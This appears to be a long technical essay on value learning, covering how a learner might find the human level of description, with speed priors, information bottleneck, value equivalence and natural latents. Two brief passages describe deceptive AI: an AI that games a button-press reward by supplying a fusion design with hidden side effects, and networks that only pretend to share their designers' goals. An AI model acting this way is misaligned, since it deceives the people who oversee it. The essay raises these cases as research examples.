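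Language might also connect a learned world model to human concepts. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) raises the possibility that learning a natural language simply means learning its ontology, and a commenter on Wentworth's post expected an advanced AI to understand English very well. Wentworth replied that understanding isn't enough, because people must still get the AI to act on the right concept. Suppose training has taught an AI to maximise how often someone presses a button, and that person promises to press it in return for a fusion generator design. The AI may know exactly what the person wants and still supply a design with side effects that nobody will notice until after the button press.

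### Whether any level is privileged

Wentworth's simplified human has one utility function and one world model, and Steiner denied that real people have either. In the comments on Wentworth's post, he argued that an observer can describe a person at several levels and attribute different wants to the person at each. He compared this to approximating π with a fraction. 3 is easy to remember, 22/7 is closer, and 355/113 is closer still. Which one to use depends on the purpose, and none is the true rational approximation. He had already denied in *The AI is the model* that there is a "One True Level Of Abstraction".

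Wentworth agreed that values make no sense in a description of a person's atoms, and that one physical system can appear to want different things at different levels. But he didn't think this leaves "human values" without a definite referent. If he programs a utility function into a robot, someone who studies the robot as an electronic circuit or as low-level machine instructions might attribute other goals to it. What he means by "the utility function I hard-coded into the robot" is still clear, because the phrase belongs to his model of the world, and that model fixes the level of description.

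The robot example shows that there can be a definite referent even when there are several readings at several levels. The example may not carry over to people, because the robot's utility function is code that somebody wrote and can point to, and Ana's is not. To identify her values, we have to rely on the everyday notion of what a person wants, which sometimes leaves the answer open, as it does for Steiner's smoker.

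Another critic of Steiner's essays on learned values argued that Steiner had shown only how hard it is to find a good description of someone's values, and that one might still exist. Steiner's closing essay, *Goodhart*, makes the stronger claim that even someone who knew the exact state of his brain could draw different conclusions about what he wants. Several models of one person can all be acceptable, and a learner needn't treat them as competing guesses at a hidden truth. In strange enough situations the models start to disagree and the notion of preference breaks down, so he wants an AI to be careful about pushing the world into such situations.

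For Wentworth, the speaker's own concept picks out the level at which Ana has values. For Steiner, the choice of level should follow from how people want to be modelled. Neither expects physics alone to determine it. The difference between their views matters most when acceptable models disagree. If there is a definite fact about whether Ana's idea of health includes the steady-flow pump, a learner can treat the disagreement as uncertainty and gather more evidence. Otherwise, more evidence about her past won't settle the question, and the learner needs information about how she would like such cases handled.

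### Values about populations, reefs and viruses

The commenter on Steiner's 2019 claim wanted a large population to live happy lives. Population statistics can leave out part of this value. For example, annual surveys in two societies might both find every year that 10% of people are miserable. In one society, misery passes from person to person, and everybody spends about a tenth of their life in it. In the other, a tenth of the people are miserable from birth to death and everyone else is fine. Most people would care which society they brought about, even though the survey results are the same. Someone who wishes a population well usually has whole lives in mind, even when the population is very large.

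Other values seem to belong at a larger scale. A conservationist who wants a coral reef to survive accepts that fish eat one another there every day. If a learner restated her wish as concern for each fish, it might try to protect the prey from the predators and ruin the reef. A description in terms of individual animals would misrepresent her values, just as one in terms of organs may misrepresent Ana's.

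Very small things usually matter to people because of their effects on something else. Ana wants to be rid of a virus because it makes her ill. If doctors found that the virus was harmless and something else was causing her symptoms, she would stop caring about the virus.

All these values still fit in a human-scale ontology, but they make it less plausible that one narrow range of levels covers everything people value. Even one person's values can be at very different levels. A rule that favoured models with person-sized parts could select a model that represents Ana's Fridays correctly but misrepresents the conservationist's reef.

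### When science revises the concepts

A learner also has to cope with concepts that change. People could not make plans about viruses, for example, until scientists had discovered them. Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, described a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. Its world model contains everyday objects, simple physics and some rudimentary psychology, and its goals refer to those objects. A prankster then replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function no longer receives the inputs it requires, and the robot crashes. An undetected change could be worse than a crash, and *Ontological Crisis*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, points out that a change of ontology could go undetected until something goes wrong.

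Dai argued that people face a similar problem. Their everyday models divide the world into themselves, other people and "Dumb Matter", and their values depend on this division. Pain is like a label attached to a person, and being selfish only requires treating the object labelled "self" differently from the rest. Particle physics has no such labels, yet people who learn it rarely break down. Dai's explanation is that they keep their old ontology and values and just add some rules for when to consult physics, so they never have to decide which movements of particles count as pain.

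Some readers doubted that there was a crisis. One remarked that learning that apples are made of atoms had not made them any harder to eat. *Ontological Crises* (2018) observes that writers typically choose examples in which it is moderately obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. Dai, however, worried mainly about cases in which the old categories stop working. He doubted that the everyday approach could cope with a future in which people have huge numbers of copies or merge into group minds without clear boundaries. For example, someone who believes everyone should have an equal vote would have to decide whether a person with a thousand copies gets one vote or a thousand.

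*Which values are stable under ontology* argues more confidently that such shifts do no damage. Someone who values faith in God may value it so much that she refuses ever to change her mind. She may instead value something that comes with it, such as a sense of purpose, and can pursue that directly once her faith is gone. Or she may have valued an accurate picture of the world and believed that God was part of it. This argument works fairly well for lost faith, which Dai didn't consider a severe crisis either, because an ontology without gods still contains people. It works less well for copying people. One body, one set of memories and one continuous life have always gone together, so a person may have no settled view about which of them matters once they separate.

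Dai took seriously the possibility that human values have no principled translation, which would give people good reason for nihilism. One commenter thought the problem was closer to the opposite, because many translations would keep the robot collecting coins in its original surroundings but differ everywhere else. Ana's medical records also allow many translations that differ in other situations.

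Freezing people's present concepts to avoid the issue could also preserve their mistakes. A machine that had learned about health from a believer in the four humours, and kept that concept fixed, would still be trying to balance blood and bile. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* suggests a different default, modelled on how science treats old observations. Sun-centred astronomy still has to explain why the Sun appears to rise each day, and similarly, values should survive a new theory of what the world contains. On this principle, the value of health should survive the discovery of germs, but what it requires in a case like Ana's pump remains open.

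People revise their concepts all the time, and the alignment researcher Abram Demski, in a reply to Wentworth, suggested that the machine should learn the ways of doing so that they would endorse on reflection. *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises the related puzzle of how a system could be guaranteed to extend human concepts safely without any knowledge of human values. One critic saw no need for the system to answer every question. It could answer "ambiguous" when asked whether a diamond is still the same diamond after someone has taken it apart and reassembled it molecule by molecule. That may be enough for a machine that only reports on the world, but one that must decide whether to protect the diamond also needs to know what its owner cares about.

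Keeping human concepts can also cause harm when they are applied to other kinds of minds. Kulveit (2025) argues in *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology* that AI systems don't need to feel isolated or identify with a single running instance, but may come to do so because people shape them in the human image. If such systems can suffer, a value learner that gave them today's idea of a self could make their lives worse, even while using only concepts that people recognise.

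## Limiting what the learner can compute or must predict

A learner tends to model fine detail because detail improves its predictions. A designer could penalize it for the computation that detail requires, or stop rewarding it for predicting things nobody cares about. Researchers have formalized both ideas, mostly for other purposes. Either method can keep a learner from simulating every particle, but the resulting model depends on a compute limit or prediction target that somebody has to choose.

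### Charging for running time

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure of complexity that counts a program's running time as well as its length. The Kt complexity of some data x is

Kt(x) = min over p of [ |p| + log₂ t(p, x) ],

where p is any program that prints x, |p| is its length in bits and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time costs as much as making the program one bit longer.

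Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, used a similar idea to make predictions. He objected that Solomonoff's method gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. His alternative rests on a postulate, which Schmidhuber (2003) explains in *The New AI*: the total prior probability of everything that cannot be computed within t steps should be at most inversely proportional to t. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, showed that his prior equals, up to a constant factor,

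S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x),

where the sum covers every program whose output begins with x. They also proposed a variant that follows Levin's measure more directly:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x).

Under either prior, a program that takes a thousand times as long as another of the same length gets a thousandth of the weight. This lowers the rank of a full physical simulation, but perhaps by less than one would expect. Suppose, for illustration, that a simulation of the universe needs 10^120 steps to reproduce the footage from Ana's club, and a human-scale model needs 10^15. Under Kt, running time adds 399 bits to the simulation's complexity and 50 bits to the human-scale model's. The difference is 349 bits, or about 44 characters of text. A human-scale model would probably be longer than Hutter's ten-page physics program by far more than that, so the simulation could still rank higher.

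Quantum mechanics may change the result. The known general methods for exactly simulating interacting quantum particles on an ordinary computer take time that grows exponentially with the number of particles. If each particle doubles the running time, it adds one bit to the Kt complexity, and the atoms in Ana's body alone add more than 10^27 bits. A human-scale model would be far shorter than that. Nobody has proved that faster methods are impossible, but if there are none, Kt rules out exact physics.

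Kt is much less effective against models that are only somewhat too detailed. In the earlier illustration, the model with detailed physiology saved 0.01 bit per video frame and overtook the coarser model after about 19 days. If the physiological model also needs a million times as many steps per frame, Kt adds a penalty of another 20 bits. The model's savings offset that addition after 2,000 frames, or a little over a minute of video.

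The penalty is so small because it depends on the ratio of the two running times, which stays the same as the footage gets longer. Filan and colleagues proved that slow programs eventually lose all their influence under S_Kt. However, the proof covers only programs whose running time grows faster than some rival's, so it does not apply to a program that is always a million times slower.

To keep the physiological model out permanently, a designer has to penalize every step of computation. If the model uses a billion extra steps per frame to save 0.01 bit, any penalty above 10^−11 bits per step is enough to exclude it. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* lists several penalties that one could add to a neural network's training objective, based on the network's size, the average number of computations it performs or its depth as a circuit. These were meant to discourage networks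 from only pretending to share their designers' goals. Other researchers have considered speed penalties for systems that report what a model knows. In each case, the size of the penalty, which the designer chooses, determines how much detail is worth modeling.

Schmidhuber favoured speed for a different reason. He assumed that a machine with limited resources had produced the data, which would make quickly computable worlds more likely. A value learner needs a description it can compute quickly, even if its world took a lot of computation to produce. If real physics is slow to compute, a speed prior assigns it a lower probability for that reason. Finzi and colleagues avoid this mistake by setting a hard limit on running time, which restricts what the learner can run without implying anything about the world.

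The speed priors still predict well. Filan and colleagues showed that if a fast program generates the data deterministically, the number of errors made by a predictor based on S_Kt grows only logarithmically with the number of observations. But they also showed that computing S_Kt takes more than polynomial time. Their best method takes doubly exponential time, so S_Kt is far too slow to use directly.

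Penalising computation time could also steer the learner away from the models that a value learner needs. To predict Ana's Friday from what she wants, a model has to work out which of her options would get her to the club. A table of her usual Fridays gives the answer in one step. The table would have to be very long to cover every cancelled bus and closed club, but it is faster on ordinary evenings, so a strict time penalty may favour a model of her habits over a model of her wants.

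### Keeping only what is relevant to a target

A designer can also limit what the model keeps instead of how long it runs. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) starts from the fact that compression requires some notion of what matters. For example, a transcript of a speech takes far fewer bits than the sound recording and preserves every word, but it is useless for finding out who was speaking.

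Their method takes detailed data X and a target Y, and looks for a summary X̃ of the data that minimises

I(X̃; X) − β I(X̃; Y).

I stands for *mutual information*, the number of bits that knowing one thing saves, on average, when describing another. The first term measures how much detail the summary keeps, and the second measures how much the summary reveals about the target. The number β sets how much weight the second term gets relative to the first. At β = 0 the best summary puts every state into one group, and as β grows the summary becomes more detailed. Tishby and his co-authors say there is no single right trade-off.

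For example, suppose a camera films Ana at a club. She is either dancing or sitting down, and the lights are either red or blue. These four combinations are equally likely, so recording which one occurred takes two bits. The target is whether Ana says the next day that she had a good night. In 90% of cases, she says yes if she danced and no if she sat. The color of the lights doesn't affect her answer.

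Before seeing the data, one needs one bit to record her answer. Once one knows whether she danced, one still needs

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

on average, so that fact provides about 0.53 bits about her answer. Knowing the colour of the lights provides none. With β = 3, a summary that keeps only the dancing scores 1 − 3 × 0.53 = −0.59. Keeping both facts scores 0.41, keeping neither scores 0, and keeping only the lights scores 1. The lowest score is best, so the summary that records only whether Ana was dancing wins. If β were below about 1.9, recording nothing would beat it. (The full method also allows noisy summaries, which this comparison leaves out.)

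If the target is instead the main colour of the next video frame, the same calculation keeps the lights and discards the dancing, because that colour matches the present lights 90% of the time and has nothing to do with Ana. Requiring a learner to predict the camera's output in effect gives it this target. With a third target, such as the result of Ana's blood test tomorrow, the calculation would keep facts about her muscles and liver.

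The choice of target therefore sets the level of description, as Tishby and colleagues acknowledge. They introduced the target because the older approach, rate distortion theory, requires someone to specify in advance how bad each kind of error is, and they thought that specifying this arbitrarily meant choosing features arbitrarily. Their method instead uses a target variable that can often be measured, such as a transcript, but it requires knowing how often each state occurs together with each value of the target.

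Nobody can measure what Ana values, so a value learner has to use a substitute such as her answers or labels. The method then discards anything that doesn't affect the substitute, which in Wentworth's example would include a genocide that never shows up in the pictures. Even if the bottleneck produces the correct level of description, it can still omit something Ana cares about at that level.

A summary can also leave out distinctions that past data never required. Ana's medical records, for example, don't require it to distinguish between her having a normal pulse and her being able to do what she wants.

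### Modelling only what planning needs

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. It uses its model to make plans, so the model needs to be accurate only where a mistake would change how the machine assesses a plan. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) made this idea precise.

They start with a standard step in planning, the *Bellman update*. Take a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions, and a function v that gives every state a number. The update computes a new number for each state s:

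T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ].

Here A is the action that π chooses in state s, r is the immediate reward, S′ is the next state and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Repeating the update many times gives the expected total future reward from each state under the policy π.

Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets. Even if one model tracks every photon in the club and the other tracks only people, a planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same updates from both. The planner can therefore use whichever equivalent model is easiest to store or learn. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that such models can leave out aspects of the environment unrelated to the task.

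Grimm and colleagues tested this on small tasks, such as moving through four connected rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. They limited the models' capacity and trained some for value equivalence and others to predict the next state as accurately as possible. Plans made with the value-equivalent models earned more reward, and the advantage was especially clear when capacity was tight. Grimm and colleagues also argue that value equivalence helps explain the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a model it has learned. In *New year, new research agenda post*, Steiner guessed that powerful AI would come from MuZero's successors long before it came from GPT's. If so, a value learner might have to work with a world model of this kind.

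The principle needs a reward, however, and although a game's score provides one, a value learner is still trying to find out what the reward is. Suppose the learner first guesses that Ana wants exercise. A simple value-equivalent model for that guess records how much she moves, treats an hour of salsa the same as an hour on a treadmill, and leaves out her friends and the music. When Ana later turns down a free gym membership, the learner cannot consider that she goes out to be with her friends, because its model no longer represents them, and so it has lost the evidence that would have corrected its first guess.

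One response is to keep a model that works for every value function Ana might have. Grimm and colleagues showed what this costs. In a world with ten states and two actions, the probabilities of moving between states contain 180 free numbers. If the set of policies covers both actions, their upper bound on how many of these remain free is

10 × (20 − 2k),

where k is the number of value functions that no combination of the others can reproduce. The bound is 180 for one function and falls by 20 with each further one. With ten functions it reaches zero, and only the true model is left. A learner that keeps an open mind about Ana's values therefore has to model everything, and a learner that models only what matters must already know a good deal about her values.

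A middle way is to consider only value functions stated in human-scale terms. Grimm and colleagues note that if a planner groups states into clusters, its model only needs the correct probabilities of moving from one cluster to another. If someone supplies clusters such as "Ana is dancing" and "Ana is on the bus", value equivalence indicates how much detail a planner needs to use them. That could greatly reduce the computation needed to plan with human-scale models. But the principle doesn't supply the clusters. It also doesn't exclude detailed models, since the true model is value equivalent for every set of policies and functions.

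### The structure a limited observer can learn

These remedies all require someone to choose what is relevant. Finzi and colleagues asked how much a learner can get from data when nobody specifies a task and the only limit is on computing power. Their answer takes the program P* that their time-limited two-part code selects for data X and a limit of T steps, and splits the total description length into two quantities:

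S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[ log₂ 1/P*(X) ].

S_T, the *epiplexity* of the data, is the length of the best program and measures the structure the learner has found. H_T, the *time-bounded entropy*, measures what still looks random to the learner. Both depend on T, so the same data can contain more structure for one learner than another.

The researchers estimated epiplexity by training neural networks. A network's prediction error falls during training and then levels off, and the area between the error curve and its final level roughly estimates how much structure the network has learned. A second method is more rigorous but slower, and the two methods usually rank datasets in a similar order.

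In one experiment, networks had to predict rows of cells 48 steps ahead under three rules, all equally short to write down. Under rule 15 the cells follow a regular pattern, which the network learned quickly, so it found little structure and little randomness. Under rule 30 the network made no progress, so nearly everything looked random to it. Under rule 54 it kept improving slowly and absorbed a lot of structure. We therefore can't tell from a law's shortness whether there are useful patterns above the level of the law. In a world like rule 30, a limited learner would find no level at which to describe anything.

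Another experiment by Finzi and colleagues bears more directly on wants. It draws on an example from the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever: a model that can predict the murderer's name at the end of a detective story must have worked out who did it. The story's author didn't have to work this out, because she could choose the murderer first. To study this difference, the researchers generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities and gave the network only part of the table. The program that generated the sequences looked up each probability, while the network learned to use the visible part of the table and estimate the hidden part from the symbols it had already seen. The network's epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when the network saw all or none of it.

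Ana's tastes are hidden in much the same way. She can go out without inferring that she likes dancing, but anyone who predicts her movements does better by inferring it. This is good evidence that a limited learner can be driven to infer hidden causes that nobody labelled. It is weaker evidence that those causes will match human concepts, because the table of probabilities was the simplest account of the symbols, whereas there may be several equally good accounts of Ana's movements.

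What the learner must predict also affects how much structure it finds. With the same computing power, networks learned the most structure from web text, less from chess games and the least from small images, although the images contained the most information overall. For images, the estimated amount of structure rose considerably when the data consisted of codes from a learned codebook instead of pixels, probably because the network could then focus on larger features. Some newer systems predict a learned representation of the next frame instead of the frame itself. A designer can thus raise the level of description by changing the data, though not necessarily to that of human concepts.

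### Whether efficiency selects the human model

The level of description a learner prefers can also change as its computing power grows. In the chess experiment by Finzi and colleagues, for example, the order of the records made no difference to networks with little computing power, probably because they learned only surface statistics that both orders share. A learner that now describes people in terms of wants could describe them differently when run on more powerful hardware.

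This movement may have a limit. For data that follow the usual scaling laws, which relate a network's error to its size and the amount of training data, Finzi and colleagues calculate that epiplexity levels off as computing power increases, at a value proportional to D^(1−β). Here D is the size of the dataset and β measures how quickly more training data reduces the error (this is not the β of the information bottleneck). If β is 0.3, ten times as much data raises that value about fivefold. So a learner with a fixed dataset might eventually settle down, but a working AI keeps receiving new data. The formula also assumes smooth improvement and would not capture a sudden switch to a different kind of model.

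Steiner's sketch separates the models that carry claims about values from the AI's native ontology, so a designer could put a fixed cap on the computing power of the value-laden models and let the AI use all its computing power to predict the world. New hardware would then leave the value-laden models unchanged. The designer would still have to choose the cap, and a better search method might find a different model that fits within it.

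Steiner doubts that any such cap would lead to the human model. He accepts that people may think in terms of beliefs and desires because it is efficient, but argues that more than one model could be efficient. His evidence is that people's psychological theories have changed over history. A medieval physician might have attributed Ana's love of dancing to an excess of blood, and a Freudian to a repressed wish, while her friends would just say she enjoys it. They all have much the same brains, so limits on memory and computation cannot explain why their theories differ. A machine with other limits could learn an equally efficient model of people that nobody would recognise.

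One could reply that all these theories describe Ana as a person who wants things and acts on her beliefs, and that they differ mostly on where her wants come from. Efficiency might account for the shared part. This would partly answer Steiner's question about levels of description, because the shared part is already human-scale. Efficiency would not settle whether a smoker wants cigarettes or has an addiction, which is the kind of question on which the theories differ.

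History also can't show that the shared part is the only efficient solution, because humans produced every theory in the sample. Steiner concludes that an AI's model of people will need information from humans about humans, however it is trained. The model needs enough detail to capture what matters about Ana, but with too much detail it will stop describing her in terms of beliefs and desires.

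## Finding levels of description in the structure of the world

Steiner concluded that efficiency alone won't lead a machine to the human model of people. John Wentworth is more hopeful because he thinks the world's structure allows only a limited number of good summaries, so learners with different hardware and training will still arrive at many of the same concepts.

### What stays relevant far away

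Lang, Chan and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, explain the idea with a mouse running away from a cat. Each of the cat's hairs has some effect on its surroundings, but noise swamps that effect before it reaches the mouse in a usable form. The cat's position and direction do matter to the mouse. They would also matter to a dog or a robot vacuum cleaner, because little else about the cat has a predictable effect across the room.

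The *natural abstraction hypothesis* generalises this. Most of the detail in any part of the world has no predictable effect on things far away in space or time, and a small summary captures the detail that does. Most learners need to predict roughly the same distant things, so many different kinds of learner should end up using roughly the same summaries.

Lang, Chan and Jenner separate two claims that people often treat as one, though either could be true without the other. The first is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The second, a mathematical claim, is that the right way to describe these abstractions is as information that recurs in many places in the world or is conserved over time.

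The first claim allows learners to differ in how much they know. One might track how fast a gear turns and another its temperature, while neither tracks the motion of a particular atom inside it. But Wentworth also needs the abstractions to be roughly discrete. If learners could just as well track any weighted mixture of speed and temperature, there would be endless slightly different concepts, and a machine would have no particular reason to share ours.

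Children provide some evidence for the hypothesis, because they can learn a word from a few examples, which means they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it. But children have much the same brains as the adults who teach them, so this is weak evidence about machines. Trained neural networks are a better test, and the results are mixed.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) made the mathematical claim precise in *Natural Latents*. They call a latent variable Λ a *natural latent* over two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions.

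The first is *mediation*. Once one knows Λ, learning X₁ reveals nothing further about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

The second is *redundancy*. Either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Each condition is easy to meet on its own. X₁ itself mediates between X₁ and X₂, because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn anything more about X₂ from seeing X₁ again. A constant such as the number seven is redundant, because one can work it out from either part alone. A natural latent meets both conditions, so it has to include everything the two parts have in common and nothing that belongs to only one of them.

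Temperature comes close in a gas at equilibrium. Any chunk of many molecules gives a good estimate of the temperature, and once you know the temperature, the exact motions in one chunk don't help predict those in a distant chunk.

For example, suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 90% of the time and the other lands tails 90% of the time. Someone draws a coin and flips it 20 times. Let X₁ be the first ten flips, X₂ the last ten and Λ the kind of coin. Mediation holds exactly, because the flips are independent given the kind of coin. Redundancy nearly holds, because recording the kind of coin takes one bit before any flips but only about 0.003 bits on average after seeing ten.

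If each part were a single flip, redundancy would fail badly, because one flip leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend large parts. For a die of unknown bias, they suggest treating the first 500 rolls as one part and the next 500 as the other.

When a coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1, the bias is only approximately a natural latent, and the approximation is looser than it is for the two kinds of coin. Two batches of 1,000 flips share nearly four bits of information. If Λ records only which tenth of the range the bias falls in, then by a rough calculation one batch leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about Λ, and Λ leaves about one bit of the shared information unexplained. Recording the bias more finely would explain more but make Λ harder to recover.

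Many pairs of parts have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if each part determines the value of some quantity and the two parts are independent given that value.

### Why another model must contain the same information

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that any redundant variable is a function of any mediating variable. A variable M mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given M, and a variable R is redundant if one can recover it from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone.

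The exact case with two parts has a short proof. Fix any value m that M can take and any value r that R might take, and let p be the probability that R = r given M = m. Since R = f₁(X₁), p is the probability that f₁(X₁) = r. Since R = f₂(X₂), it is also the probability that f₂(X₂) = r. The two parts are independent given m, so both functions equal r with probability p × p. But the two functions always agree, so both equal r with probability p. Therefore

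p = p²,

which means that p is 0 or 1. Given m, every value of R is either certain or impossible, so anyone who knows M can work out R.

This matters for two learners who use different concepts. Suppose a person's concept is a natural latent over two parts of the world, and a machine uses its own variables to explain the connection between those parts. The machine's variables mediate between the parts, so they determine the person's concept, however strange the variables are. If they also form a natural latent, the person's concept determines them too, and the two differ only in how they label the same information.

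Wentworth and Lorell also proved a converse. If a person's concept mediates but isn't redundant, the guarantee fails, because the machine could use X₁ or X₂ as its variable. Both are mediators, so a concept that is a function of every possible mediator must be a function of each part.

Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately. Let ε_med be the number of bits that X₁ and X₂ still share once one knows M, and let ε_red be the most uncertainty that either part alone leaves about R. Then knowing M leaves at most

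ε_med + 2ε_red

bits of uncertainty about R. To see why, split that uncertainty into what X₁ could remove and what it could not. What it could not remove is at most ε_red. X₁ can remove the rest only by sharing information with X₂ beyond M, which is at most ε_med, or by settling something about R that X₂ leaves open, which is at most another ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell worked this out for the coin whose bias could be anything. R is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first 1,000 flips. Knowing the second 1,000 flips leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about R, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The bias mediates exactly, so by the theorem, knowing it leaves at most about 0.12 bits. The true figure is lower, partly because the first batch determines R completely, so one of the two ε_red terms is actually zero.

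The theorem assumes that both learners assign the same joint probabilities to X₁ and X₂, although they may disagree about everything else. It also assumes that they divide the world into the same two parts, and that the second learner's variables explain the whole connection between those parts.

### What this gives a value learner

Suppose we have detailed records of Ana's evenings last year (X₁) and this year (X₂), and either record alone is enough to show that she likes dancing. Then any model that fully explains why the two years resemble each other must contain the information that she likes dancing, even if it has no term for dancing or for liking. The theorem applies even if her liking is not a full natural latent, because this redundancy is enough. In value learning, we can therefore expect an AI's native ontology to determine many human concepts, even if the AI has not first been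 made to think as people do.

But the theorem guarantees only that a function exists, and doesn't limit how long the function takes to write down or compute. The positions of all the particles in and around Ana on New Year's Eve would also explain the connection between the two years, and they determine whether she likes dancing. Working out from those positions whether she does could still need the five-million-bit procedure imagined earlier. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that learners who want to communicate still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents.

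The learner also has to pick out her liking for dancing from everything else that both years reveal, such as her height, her gait and the route of the half-past-eight bus. All of these are equally recoverable under the theorem.

It also doesn't help with cases outside the records. The everyday idea of health and the list of normal organ readings agreed for every month of Ana's medical history. If they agree with certainty in all the situations that the probabilities cover, then mathematically they are one variable with two names. They differ only when a surgeon offers her the steady-flow pump. And if something Ana cares about leaves no trace in either part, like the genocide that never appears in the pictures, it isn't redundant and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

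### Levels that predict themselves

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, look for levels of description in a different way. When a computer runs the instruction c = a + b, the result depends on a and b but not on the spin of the electrons in the transistors. The researchers ask which levels in nature are self-contained in the same way.

They start with a detailed process X, such as the movement of every part of a system over time, and a coarse-graining of it, Z. They call Z *informationally closed* if

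I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z),

where I is mutual information, as in the information bottleneck. In other words, someone who wants to predict Z and already knows its history gains nothing by looking at the details.

For example, at each minute of an evening Ana is dancing with her left foot forward, dancing with her right foot forward, or sitting. If she is dancing, there is a 10% chance that she will be sitting a minute later, and otherwise she will have changed feet. If she is sitting, there is a 20% chance that she will get up, and she is equally likely to start with either foot. The coarser description "dancing or sitting" is informationally closed, because knowing which foot is forward doesn't help to predict whether she will still be dancing a minute later. If the chance of sitting down rose to 30% only when her right foot was forward, the description would no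 longer be closed.

Z is *causally closed* if one can tell apart, by looking at Z alone, all the differences in the past of X that affect what Z does next. One could then control Z without checking how X carries out the change. Rosas and colleagues proved that informational and causal closure imply each other. They caution that the causal interpretation is secure only if X includes everything relevant, since otherwise a hidden cause might produce the pattern.

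They also define a weaker property, *computational closure*. The simplest machine that predicts a process as well as possible must store certain distinctions about the past. Z is computationally closed if its simplest machine is a coarse-graining of the one for X. Informational closure guarantees this for coarse-grainings that group the states of X at each moment. One can then get the upper level's theory by simplifying the lower level's.

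Such a level would be very useful to a planner, which could work out whether Ana will be at the club without modelling how her feet move. But descriptions of real people at this level are only roughly closed. Low blood sugar or a text message she hasn't read yet can predict when she will sit down better than anything in a description of her evening so far.

Closure also doesn't select one level. In the three-state example, the full description is closed, and so is "dancing or sitting". So is the useless description that groups everything into a single state, because it never changes. Rosas and colleagues show that the closed levels of any process form a hierarchy, from full detail to a single state. They can discard levels that contribute nothing useful, such as a component that is pure noise, and merge levels that are copies of each other. Several may still remain, and the theory gives no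 basis for choosing among them. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the subject across several sciences, questions how these closures relate to the older idea that an emergent level must bring in something new.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues proposed a measure that ranks levels of description. It is the average number of bits that a system's current state provides about its next state when the system is set to each possible state equally often. If a coarser description scores higher than a finer one, they call this *causal emergence*. Suppose Ana is either sitting or doing one of three dance steps. If she is sitting, she stays seated, and if she is dancing, her next step is equally likely to be any of the three. The four detailed states score 0.81 bits, because a dance step reveals only that some dance step will follow. The two states "dancing" and "sitting" score 1 bit, because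 each determines the next state.

That result depends on the initial list of states. If the detailed description also divides sitting into three postures that follow one another at random, its score rises to one bit and the coarser level loses its advantage, even though Ana's behavior hasn't changed. A value learner that used this measure to find the human scale would need some other way to justify its initial list.

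### Condensation

A world model contains many concepts of different breadth, and Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, concerns how to organise them. *Condensation*, a review by Demski (2025), explains the theory with the example of an information desk, where clerks answer visitors' questions from notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk then has to fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible, whatever the visitor asks. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so it is better to put the equations in a separate notebook with both tags. If they were copied into the notebooks for both subjects, a clerk answering questions about the two together would fetch the same equations twice.

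*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example. A coin flip picks animals or tools as the topic, and then each of three words is chosen at random from two on that topic. If each word is stored separately, it takes two bits, so answering a question about the first two words requires reading four bits. But those words contain only three bits of information, because they share a topic. If the topic is stored once, with a tag for all three words, each word needs only one more bit, and answering any question requires reading exactly as many bits as there are bits of information in the answer. Eisenstat calls this *perfect condensation*.

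In any two perfect condensations of the same data, a concept in one, together with all the broader concepts above it, determines the matching concept and its broader concepts in the other, and vice versa. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation*, show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case with only one shared concept. They also show that condensations contain weaker natural latents, which can be recovered when any one part of the data is missing, rather than from any single part. These seem closer to everyday concepts. For example, we could tell that Ana is dancing from all the atoms in her body but one, though not from a single atom.

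Condensation suits a world with many levels because it keeps broad and narrow concepts together. In one of Gillen and Chiang's examples, 36 points on a plane fall into four clusters, which form two groups. A good condensation has a concept for the centre of each cluster, another for the centre of each group, and one more for the shape that all the clusters share.

The agreement is weaker where levels are not clearly separated. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes a picture of a tree, with one concept for its overall shape and others for its branches. If the tree is much larger than any branch, one can learn its shape without looking at a particular branch, and the concepts separate cleanly. If a branch makes up much of the tree, information about the branch gets mixed with information about the overall shape. A magnet near the temperature at which it loses its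 magnetism is a harder case, because it contains patches within patches of every size. For a simpler case, a random walk, in which a quantity moves up or down by chance at each step, Eisenstat expects each concept in one scheme to depend on a few concepts in another rather than match any one of them exactly. Whether the same holds for the magnet is an open question.

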